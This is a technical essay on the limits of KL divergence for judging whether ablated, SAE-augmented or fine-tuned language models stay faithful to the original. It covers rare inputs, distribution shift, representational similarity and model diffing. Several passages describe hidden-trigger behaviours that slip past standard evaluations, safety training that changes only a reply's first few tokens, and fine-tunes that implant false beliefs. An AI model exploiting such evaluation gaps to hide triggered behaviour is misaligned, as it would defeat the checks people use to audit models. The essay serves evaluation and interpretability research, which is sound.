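Random masks can miss problems that an adversary finds. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each shift one logit by 0.1, half of them up and half down, in a model that otherwise gives two tokens 50 per cent each. Under random masks the shifts mostly cancel, and the average divergence is about 0.01 nats. An adversary can keep every part that raises the logit and remove every part that lowers it, which raises the logit by 5 and gives a divergence of 1.8 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, for decompositions trained without an adversary, some masks made the predictions worse than random.

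But the same example shows how an adversary can be too strict. Models seem to fit more circuits into their activations than they have neurons, and the circuits that are idle on a given text still add a little noise, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. An adversary that can choose different masks for every text can make this noise add up instead, so that idle circuits look important. Requiring a low divergence under every possible mask would then rule out decompositions that most researchers would accept.

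In the evaluation, the adversary must therefore use the same values of r for all the texts in a batch. Noise that pushes a logit up on one text will often push it down on another, so shared values should do damage mainly where the decomposition has a systematic flaw. This makes the divergence of 40.2 nats harder to attribute to random noise. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and expect that better training could improve it considerably.

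They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest starting with ablations someone might actually want to make. For example, a researcher might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing parts that are important only in texts about biology. Predictions on other texts should stay the same. A mask chosen for this purpose is unlikely to line up the noise on many unrelated texts, so the result at 320 steps may be far too pessimistic for this edit. The researcher can check this by making the edit and measuring the KL divergence on those other texts.

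## Inputs that an average divergence does not cover

Even a search for the most damaging ablation uses only texts that a researcher chose in advance. If a modified model differs from the original only on other texts, neither that search nor an average divergence will show it. The average will also hardly change if the models differ on just a handful of tokens within the chosen texts.

### The arithmetic of rare inputs

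Suppose a modified model has a KL divergence of 10 nats at one token in every 100,000 and matches the original exactly at all the others. Its mean divergence is 0.0001 nats, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3 8B stored at 8 bits. But 10 nats is a drastic change, enough to reduce a token's probability from almost 1 to about 1 in 22,000.

The evaluation text may also contain none of these tokens. If they occur independently, a text of 100,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a researcher needs about 300,000 tokens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The three texts that raised the mean loss of GPT-2 XL without layer normalisation were noticeable only because their losses were so extreme.

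A behaviour can also be rare because the model seldom produces it, even on an ordinary prompt. Suppose the original model begins its reply with an unwanted token once in a billion times, and the modified model does so once in 100,000. At that position, KL(p||q) is 0.00001 nats and KL(q||p) is 0.00008. Both values are small enough to overlook, but a service that used the modified model to answer a million such prompts a day would give about ten of these replies daily.

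Behaviours with hidden triggers are even harder to detect. Someone can train a model to behave normally except when a particular phrase or situation occurs, and fine-tuning can create similar conditional behaviour by accident. If the evaluation text doesn't contain the trigger, the behaviour adds nothing to the divergence, and using more text of the same kind won't help. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* explains that standard evaluations often miss such behaviours, which users then encounter after release.

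### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The evaluation text can also lack an entire category of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified models that match the original on familiar data still match it on new kinds of data. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. The attention head in its second layer does this by comparing nesting depths.

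The researchers simplified this head in three ways. They kept only a few dimensions of its queries and keys, replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones, or made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences, while the third needs no data.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When nesting was deeper than 10, the original closed about 75 per cent of brackets correctly. At depths 11 and 12, a version with eight dimensions did poorly in some cases that the original handled well.

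The third simplification failed in the opposite direction, matching the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone who studied it in place of the original would overestimate the original's accuracy on deeply nested brackets.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the fitted versions kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that matter mainly on harder sequences. Fitting the versions to more varied data might help, but only if the researcher knows which data to add. They could still lose a feature that accounts for little of the variation between activations.

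They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified heads agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce agreement. The worst case was a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75 per cent of the time on Java and as little as 61 per cent on other languages.

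The models were small, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. They also measured agreement on the top prediction, not KL divergence between outputs. But a more sensitive measure might not have revealed the problem on the familiar data, because the fitted simplifications lost information that was rarely needed there.

Work on SAEs gives some support for the same concern in larger models. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) inserted SAEs into five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the change in loss on five datasets. The results varied more between datasets for SAEs trained on web text than for those trained on text the model itself had generated.

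### Where in a reply the divergence falls

An average over positions can also hide a change that affects only part of each reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with versions that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. For each pair of models, the paper computed KL(modified||original) at every token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

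Changing the opening of a reply is nearly enough to make a model refuse. Forcing replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama without safety training, and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. These models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed by making them start one.

Averaging the divergence over a whole reply would make safety training's large effect on the first few tokens look mild. If the divergence is 4 nats at each of the first five tokens and 0.02 at each of the other 295, the mean is 0.086 nats, which is within the range for storing a model's weights in 4 bits. The mean would also hide that, once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it with much the same probabilities as the original.

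Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After the first few words of a refusal, the original model already predicts the rest with some confidence, so training has less to correct. They prove that the training signal at later tokens becomes tiny if the original model is nearly certain of each one. In their measurements, however, the original model's average probability for the right token levelled off at around 0.5. The gradient on that token's logit is one minus its probability, so it is still about half its maximum. Their argument therefore explains why the signal is weaker at later tokens, but not why it would almost disappear.

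*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that the weights affecting early tokens receive gradients from more terms of the loss because those tokens influence every later prediction. If this were the main cause, any fine-tuning should concentrate its changes at the start of the reply. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, only partly supports this. Supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model raised the divergence throughout the reply, although most at the beginning.

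Reinforcement learning on mathematics changed far fewer positions. The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence on the trained models' own answers and found it near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions with one training method and more than 98 per cent with another. The divergence was highest at the start of the answers and rose slightly at the end, but individual answers had high values scattered throughout.

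Those few positions accounted for the improvement. As the model trained by the second method generated text, the team let the original model choose the next token wherever the two diverged strongly. Replacing about 5 per cent of tokens this way cut accuracy on a mathematics competition from 25.5 per cent to about 8 per cent, the original model's level. For the first method, replacing about 10 per cent of tokens erased a gain of more than 36 percentage points.

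Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the request before deciding how to respond, and the divergence between the versions with and without safety training peaks near that decision. Unlike a single mean, a plot of divergence against token position distinguishes these cases.

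### What an SAE certificate guarantees

A formal guarantee might seem to solve the problem of untested inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive one for models with an SAE inserted. It puts an upper limit on the original model's average loss, calculated through the SAE:

original's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + loss gap + Δ × mismatch + sampling margin

Here the SAE may use only features that occurred in a separate calibration text. The loss gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. The mismatch is the share of inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration text, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The margin accounts for the error from measuring only a sample of texts.

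The guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence for random 32-token pieces of English web text. It requires the texts to be independent and the model, SAE and feature list to be fixed beforehand. The loss must also have a maximum, so the researchers mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess. They count the guarantee as informative if its upper limit on the loss is below the loss from uniform guessing.

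| Model | Measured loss, bits per token | Limit without the SAE | Limit through the SAE | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

These limits come from 2,000 to 5,008 texts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct limit is tighter, but it provides no information about the SAE. They also calculate a stricter version that allows for every possible feature list of the same size, whose limits are only 0.5 to 1.7 bits below uniform guessing.

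Being informative in this sense is a very low standard for faithfulness. The loss with the SAE is roughly the original's loss plus the gap, so the gap counts about twice. With enough texts and no mismatch, Llama would pass with any gap below about 5.8 bits. A gap of that size would make the typical probability of the right token about 56 times smaller. With an SAE at layer 20, Llama's top prediction matched the original's only 36 per cent of the time and the KL divergence was 3.9 bits (2.7 nats), yet even the stricter certificate was informative with 450,000 texts.

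The SAE at layer 30 had a much lower divergence, but at 0.77 nats it was still higher than that of Llama 3 8B stored at 2 bits. This may be partly because the researchers kept 64 active features, while this SAE was designed for 192.

The certificate also does not rule out failures on rare inputs. Mixing in a uniform guess limits the difference at any token to about 17 bits for Llama, so a complete failure at one token in 100,000 adds at most 0.00017 bits to the average gap. A certificate for ordinary English does not automatically apply to other text either. When the researchers measured the terms again with 15 per cent of tokens replaced at random, the certificates stayed informative, but they were not informative on entirely random tokens.

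A researcher could instead bound the average KL divergence directly, after the same smoothing. This would be closer to what faithfulness requires, but the sampling margin would be large. With the inequality used for the direct limits, reducing the margin to 0.01 bits for Llama would take about 4.3 million texts.

### Better summaries and better text

Reporting the median as well as a high percentile helps. A mean far above the median suggests that a few positions account for much of the divergence. Even the 99.9th percentile does not reveal a change that affects only one token in 100,000, so a researcher looking for changes that rare also needs the maximum divergence and the inputs that produced it.

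High percentiles need large samples. According to *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), 1,049 independent inputs are enough to set an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. For the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 per cent confidence, their example uses 31,236 inputs. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a few long documents provide much less evidence than their token count suggests.

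Measuring divergence separately for each kind of text can reveal a problem that the overall mean hides. If 99 per cent of the evaluation text is prose with a divergence of 0.005 nats and the rest is code with a divergence of 0.5 nats, the mean is only about 0.01 nats. *SAVeR²* (2026) splits the text this way to check a safety-trained model, and reports a high divergence on safety prompts and a very low one on general prompts. This is the intended result, but a low average on general prompts can still hide rare changes.

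It also helps to include text that should elicit the behaviour under study, as Qi and colleagues did, but someone has to think of the behaviour first. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests, which people write for risks they already know about. Even methods designed to find differences between models can miss them. In one experiment in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a fine-tuned model implicitly assumed that its user was female. Two automated methods compared its outputs with the original model's and found that its replies were shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption.

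Text generated by the models themselves can show drift that fixed text misses, but it doesn't reliably cover unusual inputs from users. Cho and colleagues had Gemma 2B generate 121 million tokens from an empty prompt, and more than 6 per cent of the model's vocabulary never appeared in the output.

### Searching for the largest divergence

A researcher can look for bad inputs by ranking many inputs by their divergence and reading those with the highest values. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and computed KL(original||circuit) for all million pairs.

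| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The means are already high, perhaps partly because the pairs differed in more ways than in the original tests. The worst cases still revealed details that the means did not. In the task of choosing a name, many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit matter when the sentence is romantic. In the task of predicting a later year, the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

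Rare outputs call for a different kind of search. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a known failure occurs by exaggerating the difference between two models. In their main example, they fine-tuned a Qwen model to avoid an insecure way of comparing secret codes. Two thousand attempts typically contained no failures, and measuring the rates directly took a few hundred thousand. They instead sampled from an artificial model:

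log p_α = log p + α (log p − log q) − log Z

Here p is the original model's distribution, q is the fine-tuned model's, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the original, while positive values move past the original in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The researchers then extrapolated back to the original and fine-tuned models. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

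This method needs a known failure, suitable prompts and both models' full distributions. It also assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α. A researcher can look for unknown behaviours that fine-tuning added by exaggerating the change in the other direction and reading the results. *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a more open-ended approach, in which an AI agent looks for differences between two models and then tests them.

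A search of this kind cannot prove that the worst case is harmless, because the largest divergence it finds is only a lower bound on the largest that exists. An unrestricted search may also return nonsense that no user would type. Hidden triggers are especially hard to find this way if a partial trigger has no effect. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token strings.

Comparing the models' internals can sometimes narrow the search. A study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread tracked how an SAE's features changed through successive rounds of fine-tuning and isolated features linked to the hidden behaviour in two deliberately modified models. The method requires both versions of the model and the data used to train them, which an outside researcher may not have.

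## Whether similar outputs mean similar internals

Even a search that covered every possible input would compare only predictions. Researchers have proved what zero KL divergence on every input implies about a model's internals, but only for the last vector before the logits.

### When the outputs are exactly equal

A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final vector f(x), which depends on the context x, and the token's unembedding vector, which comes from the output matrix and is the same in every context. Two models can have different vectors and still produce the same logits. For example, doubling the first entry of every final vector and halving the first entry of every unembedding vector leaves all the logits unchanged.

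Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate a theorem from earlier work about such changes. Suppose two models have final vectors of the same size and give the same next-token distribution in every context. If one of them also satisfies a diversity condition, then

f(x) = A f′(x)

where f′(x) is the second model's final vector and A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all contexts. The unembedding vectors are related by the matching inverse map, apart from a constant vector added to all of them.

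The diversity condition requires the final vectors and the unembedding vectors to vary in every direction of the space. This is possible only if there are more tokens than dimensions, as in GPT-2 Small, which has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. A model would fail the condition if all its unembedding vectors had the same first entry. The first entry of the final vector would then add the same amount to every logit. The softmax cancels this shared amount, so that entry could take any value without changing the model's predictions.

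If two models give the same output distribution, the difference between any two tokens' logits is the same in both models. Suppose we choose a reference token and 768 others whose unembedding vectors are linearly independent after subtracting the reference token's vector from each. The 768 logit differences then give 768 linear equations for the 768 entries of f(x), which have exactly one solution. These differences are also linear in f′(x), so f(x) must be a linear function of f′(x).

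A linear match matters because researchers often look for concepts with a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a vector's entries. If a linear probe can detect a concept in one model's final vectors, another can detect it in the other model's. If the modification leaves the output matrix unchanged, as inserting an SAE does, A is the identity and the final vectors are equal.

None of this applies to earlier layers. The theorem places no restriction on how a model computes its final vector, so one model could have four layers and the other forty. Nielsen and colleagues describe a similar result for intermediate layers as an open problem.

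### A small divergence with unrelated representations

In practice, a modified model's predictions are close to the original's but not equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the theorem does not extend to this case when closeness is measured by KL divergence. The divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map comes close to matching their final vectors.

Their construction works with as few as four tokens and two dimensions. In the first model, the unembedding vectors of tokens A, B, C and D point to 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, each with length ρ. In every context, the final vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the most likely token's vector. In the second model, the vectors of B and C are swapped, so the order around the clock is A, C, B, D, and each final vector moves with its token. Both models then have the same most likely token in every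 context and give it the same logit.

When that token is A, the first model's logits for A, B, C and D are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0, and the second model's are ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. The models differ only in the probabilities they give B and C, which become very small as ρ grows. By symmetry, the divergence is the same when the token is B, C or D.

| Length ρ | Probability of the preferred token | KL divergence (nats) |
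|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.129 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.015 |
| 9 | 99.98% | 0.0011 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.00007 |

The final vectors do not depend on ρ, so the two models' vectors differ by the same amount even as the divergence goes to zero. The vectors for A and C point in opposite directions in the first model but are at right angles in the second. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so even the best one reproduces only half of the variation in the second model's vectors.

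Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never exceeded 0.001. Storing a model in 8 bits typically causes a divergence well above 0.0001 nats.

### Distances that do limit the difference

KL divergence misses the exchange because it weights each log-ratio by the token's probability. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that counts improbable tokens as much as probable ones. For each token, they take its log-probability across many contexts and rescale it by how much it varies relative to a reference token. They then compute the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' rescaled values. The distance is roughly the largest of these standard deviations across tokens. It also includes the same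 calculation with tokens and contexts swapped, plus two terms with little weight that make the distance zero only when the distributions are equal. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is guaranteed to be at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, this guarantee is informative only if the distance is below 0.00065. The calculation also has to cover all but one of the tokens, however rare. The result is therefore of little practical use for checking a modified language model, but it shows which kind of distance could work.

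The team also looked for exchanged clusters in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and limited the final vectors to two dimensions so they could plot them. In one training run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two classifiers had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

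This shows that equally good models can arrange their representations differently. But it is not an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.13 nats, which is large when a uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of 2.3 nats. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where each has two neighbours, while a language model's representations have far more dimensions.

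A second experiment suggests that larger networks learn more similar representations. The researchers trained networks of five widths to label points in a plane by their angle, using 20 random seeds for each width. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance, and their representations were more alike.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced the distance with a simpler one, the root-mean-square size of the difference between the two models' logit vectors, after shifting each vector to have a mean of zero. A small logit distance implies similar final vectors and preserves concepts that a linear probe can detect. They also proved that KL divergence limits the logit distance if no probability is below some minimum τ:

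logit distance² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

The limit is far too loose for a language model. If GPT-2's lowest probability were one in ten billion and the KL divergence were 0.01 nats, the inequality would allow a typical logit to differ by about 2,000, although no two logits in such a model can be more than 23 apart.

They tested the practical consequences by distilling image classifiers. The original model, or teacher, learned to recognise 33 kinds of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Its students learned only from the teacher's predictions about the kind of bird.

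| Model | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL did about as well as its teacher on birds, yet a probe could detect the attributes barely better than chance (0.03). A distilled model may therefore be a poor substitute for the original when studying the original's concepts. However, the student trained on logit differences also had the lower KL divergence from the teacher, so some of the gap between the students' probe results may arise because KL training had not brought its student as close to the teacher as it could. The researchers have not yet repeated the experiment on language models, and they acknowledge that matching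 the logits of unlikely labels may teach a student noise.

### What the theorem means for a fine-tuned copy

A brief fine-tune is unlikely to produce anything like the exchange of B and C, because it would have to swap tokens' unembedding vectors, which normally shift only a little. If the researcher freezes the output matrix, the exchange is impossible.

The construction also achieves a low divergence by making every prediction nearly certain, but language models are rarely that certain on ordinary prose. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so representations can still differ greatly. That is true within any one context, but the plausible tokens change from one context to the next, so a long and varied text tests far more of the logits than a ten-class image problem does.

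In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues consider why separately trained models often have similar representations even though a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee it. They mention that the early phase of training may settle much of the structure. This explanation applies even more strongly to a fine-tuned copy, which shares all of the original's pretraining.

A low divergence together with a shared starting point is therefore good evidence that the final vectors are similar, though much of that evidence probably comes from the shared starting point. A researcher can check the similarity by fitting a linear map between the two models' final vectors on some texts and testing it on others. Even if the final vectors are similar, the earlier layers may work differently. The GPT-2 models without layer normalisation, for instance, kept their confidence neurons after those neurons had stopped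 working.

### Weights that drift while outputs barely move

Training runs give another view of how loosely internals and outputs are connected. In the work that produced the scale of KL divergences, Kishino and colleagues also measured how fast Pythia models moved during late training. They fitted a power law to the squared distance from a starting checkpoint:

squared distance ∝ (number of steps)^c

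For a random walk, the exponent c is 1, so ten times as many steps give ten times the squared distance. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the weights had exponents between 0.83 and 1.1, close to that of a random walk. For the vectors of log-probabilities, whose squared distance is proportional to the estimated KL divergence, the exponents were between 0.15 and 0.33. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as many steps multiply the divergence by only 1.6.

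Kishino and colleagues point to the many settings of the weights that give the same outputs, such as those with reordered neurons, but describe this explanation as preliminary. Reordering seems an unlikely cause over a few thousand small steps. A simpler explanation is that the loss pulls the weights back whenever they move in a direction that affects predictions, but lets them drift in other directions. Random fluctuations that differ at every checkpoint but don't accumulate would also produce a low exponent.

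The exponent was lowest for the smallest model (410 million weights) and highest for the largest (6.9 billion). The outputs of larger models may therefore be less settled late in training, but five models from one family is a small sample.

These results strengthen the case against judging a copy by how far its weights have moved. But the drift in the weights might still have gradually changed how the model computes its predictions, and checking for that requires looking at the activations.

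### Swapping activations between two models

One way to compare two models' internals is to move an activation from one to the other and see whether the receiving model can use it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions. The task was to track objects in seven boxes. Each model read a list of sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and then had to complete "Box F contains the".

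The researchers first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads compute the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and the last group attends to it and copies the object's name. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the activations of the other heads with their averages.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit |
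|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. The team also searched for circuits directly in the two arithmetic models and found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. Heads in corresponding groups also performed the same functions.

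To find the source of the improvement, the researchers ran Llama-7B and a model fine-tuned on arithmetic on the same prompt, then copied the output of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the last group's output raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially.

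KL divergence could not have shown this. The arithmetic models' accuracy was 16 percentage points higher, so their predictions on this task had clearly changed, yet Llama-7B could still use their activations. Large differences in output can therefore come from a stronger version of the same mechanism. A difference in output still proves a difference somewhere in the computation, but that difference may be only one of strength.

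Swapping the last group of heads is weaker evidence than it looks. Those heads write the name of the object into the residual stream, so copying their output into Llama-7B practically supplies the answer. The swap shows that the two models represent the answer similarly, but it is little evidence of how they compute it. The heads that pass on the position provide a better test, because Llama-7B still has to use the position to look up the object. Prakash and colleagues also kept every feed-forward sublayer in all their circuits, so they could have missed changes there. They acknowledge that one task and three fine-tuned models can't establish a general rule.

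Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible conclusion in *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, using artificial tasks and a model trained on simple stories. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" over them. An ability that had disappeared from the outputs could return after a few steps of further training. This suggests that a copy used as a proxy probably retains most of the original's mechanisms but may no longer use all of them.

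### Reusing a sparse autoencoder

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model also works on another, the two models probably represent many of the same features in the same directions. Researchers already rely on SAEs transferring between related models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then applying it to versions with further training.

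*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested such a transfer on Gemma-2-2B. Inserting an SAE trained on the base model raised the base model's loss by 0.863 nats and the chat version's by 0.886, on about 409,000 tokens of web text. The paper concludes that the SAE transfers. The two increases are close, but each cuts the typical probability of the right token by more than half, so the SAE could be missing a great deal in both models. The test also used web text instead of conversations, where chat training should matter most.

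A base model's SAE can miss chat-specific features. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning also changes how strongly a model uses features it already had. Successful transfer of the SAE to the fine-tuned model supports this, but a feature can also keep its direction and respond to the same text while later layers start using it differently.

A crosscoder can also represent features that fine-tuning added, because it learns from both models together. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the standard design, which encodes the two models' activations on the same text, averages the results, keeps the strongest features, and reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder. Each feature has one decoder vector for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. The length of the base model's vector divided by the sum of both lengths is about 0.5 for a shared feature and about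 1 for a feature found only in the base model.

This produces a list of candidate differences, which no single divergence could provide. But the ratio compares only lengths, so a feature would still score 0.5 if its two vectors were equally long but pointed in different directions. Researchers should also compare the directions, then intervene on the feature in both models to see whether it has the same effect.

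### What a low-rank adapter adds

Other work subtracts the original's activations from the copy's and studies the difference. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instructions using LoRA with ranks from 4 to 32. SAEs trained on the original model reconstructed the activation differences with errors of 1.1 to 2.5 times the size of the difference, which is worse than the error of 1 from always returning zeros. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

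Prasanth K concludes that adapters write to directions that the original model's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can't represent, and that audits based on those SAEs may miss what fine-tuning added. The evidence for this is weak, because the SAEs had learned to reconstruct whole activations but were tested on differences between two activations, which are a very different kind of input. A fairer test would give them the adapted model's full activations and check whether the reconstruction error is higher than for the original model's.

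The geometric comparisons have a similar problem. For each new feature, Prasanth K took the closest of 16,384 original features and found an average cosine similarity of 0.071, against an expected value of about zero for random directions. But zero is the expected value for a single random pair, and the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.067. The paper also reports an average angle of 74 degrees between the main directions of the two sets, while random sets of that size would give about 77. The new features are therefore hardly closer to the original ones than chance, but two SAEs trained on the original model might also differ a lot, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks this comparison.

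On test prompts, Prasanth K's adapted models gave the same outputs as the original, although their activations had measurably changed. The change was relatively small. A standard similarity score between the two models' activations, which equals 1 when they match up to rotation and scale, stayed above 0.93 in every layer tested. Identical text does not prove that the probabilities, which KL divergence compares, were identical. Because the outputs did not change, Prasanth K could not test whether the new directions had any effect. These adapters were trained to follow instructions, unlike the ones that moved a model's activations slightly closer to the original's by compensating for an SAE.

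### Fine-tuning's contribution at each layer

A plain difference in activations mixes what a layer does differently with what it inherits from earlier layers. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separate the two by giving both versions of a layer the same input. They run the fine-tuned model on a prompt. At each layer they also compute what the original layer would have added to the residual stream, and subtract it from what the fine-tuned layer adds. The remainder is the fine-tuning component. They add up each kind of contribution over all layers, at the last token, and calculate

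tuning contribution = |F| / (|P| + |F|)

where P is the total from the original layers, F is the total from fine-tuning, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If |P| is 300 and |F| is 100, the tuning contribution is 0.25.

The split captures something that affects the model's output. When Nuti and colleagues made the fine-tuning component 25 per cent larger in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24 per cent. The fine-tuning contribution was also much lower on web text than on conversations, as expected after chat training.

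Their most relevant experiment compared this measure with a simpler one, the distance between the two models' final vectors. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with a growing number of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. As the examples accumulated, the final vectors at first became more alike, but the tuning contribution rose, even though the model's next token had stopped changing. The layers altered by fine-tuning evidently contributed more while the final vector moved closer to the original model's. A KL divergence at that position would probably have shown the models converging.

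Because the measure adds up the vectors before taking their size, it misses a change that fine-tuning makes in layer 5 and reverses in layer 10. It also gives the amount of change without showing what changed, and some of that amount may lie in directions that don't affect later layers. Nuti and colleagues prove that the final vectors stay close if the fine-tuning component is small, as measured by the ratio's highest value across layers. But their limit on the distance between the vectors contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. For 32 layers this factor could easily be in the billions, so in practice the theorem doesn't show that a given contribution is small enough to keep the final vectors close.

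### Readable traces of narrow training

The activation differences can also reveal what a copy learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations halfway through the network, separately for each of the first five tokens.

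The averages were easy to interpret once the researchers converted them into tokens. The baking model's tokens included "Culinary" and the financial model's included "stocks". Adding the difference to the model's activations while it wrote made its text more like its training data, even on unrelated requests. An AI agent given these results and allowed five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases. Without the results but with 50 prompts, it did so in 39 per cent.

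A KL divergence on the same web texts would probably not have been zero, but it would not have revealed that the fine-tuning was about baking or finance. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activation along the difference direction with the original's, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of them, so the trace was making their predictions slightly worse. They interpret this as overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always representing baking, whatever the text.

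The traces mostly disappear with more varied training. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened them considerably, and after adding one for every example, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose. In one model, even the smaller amount also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

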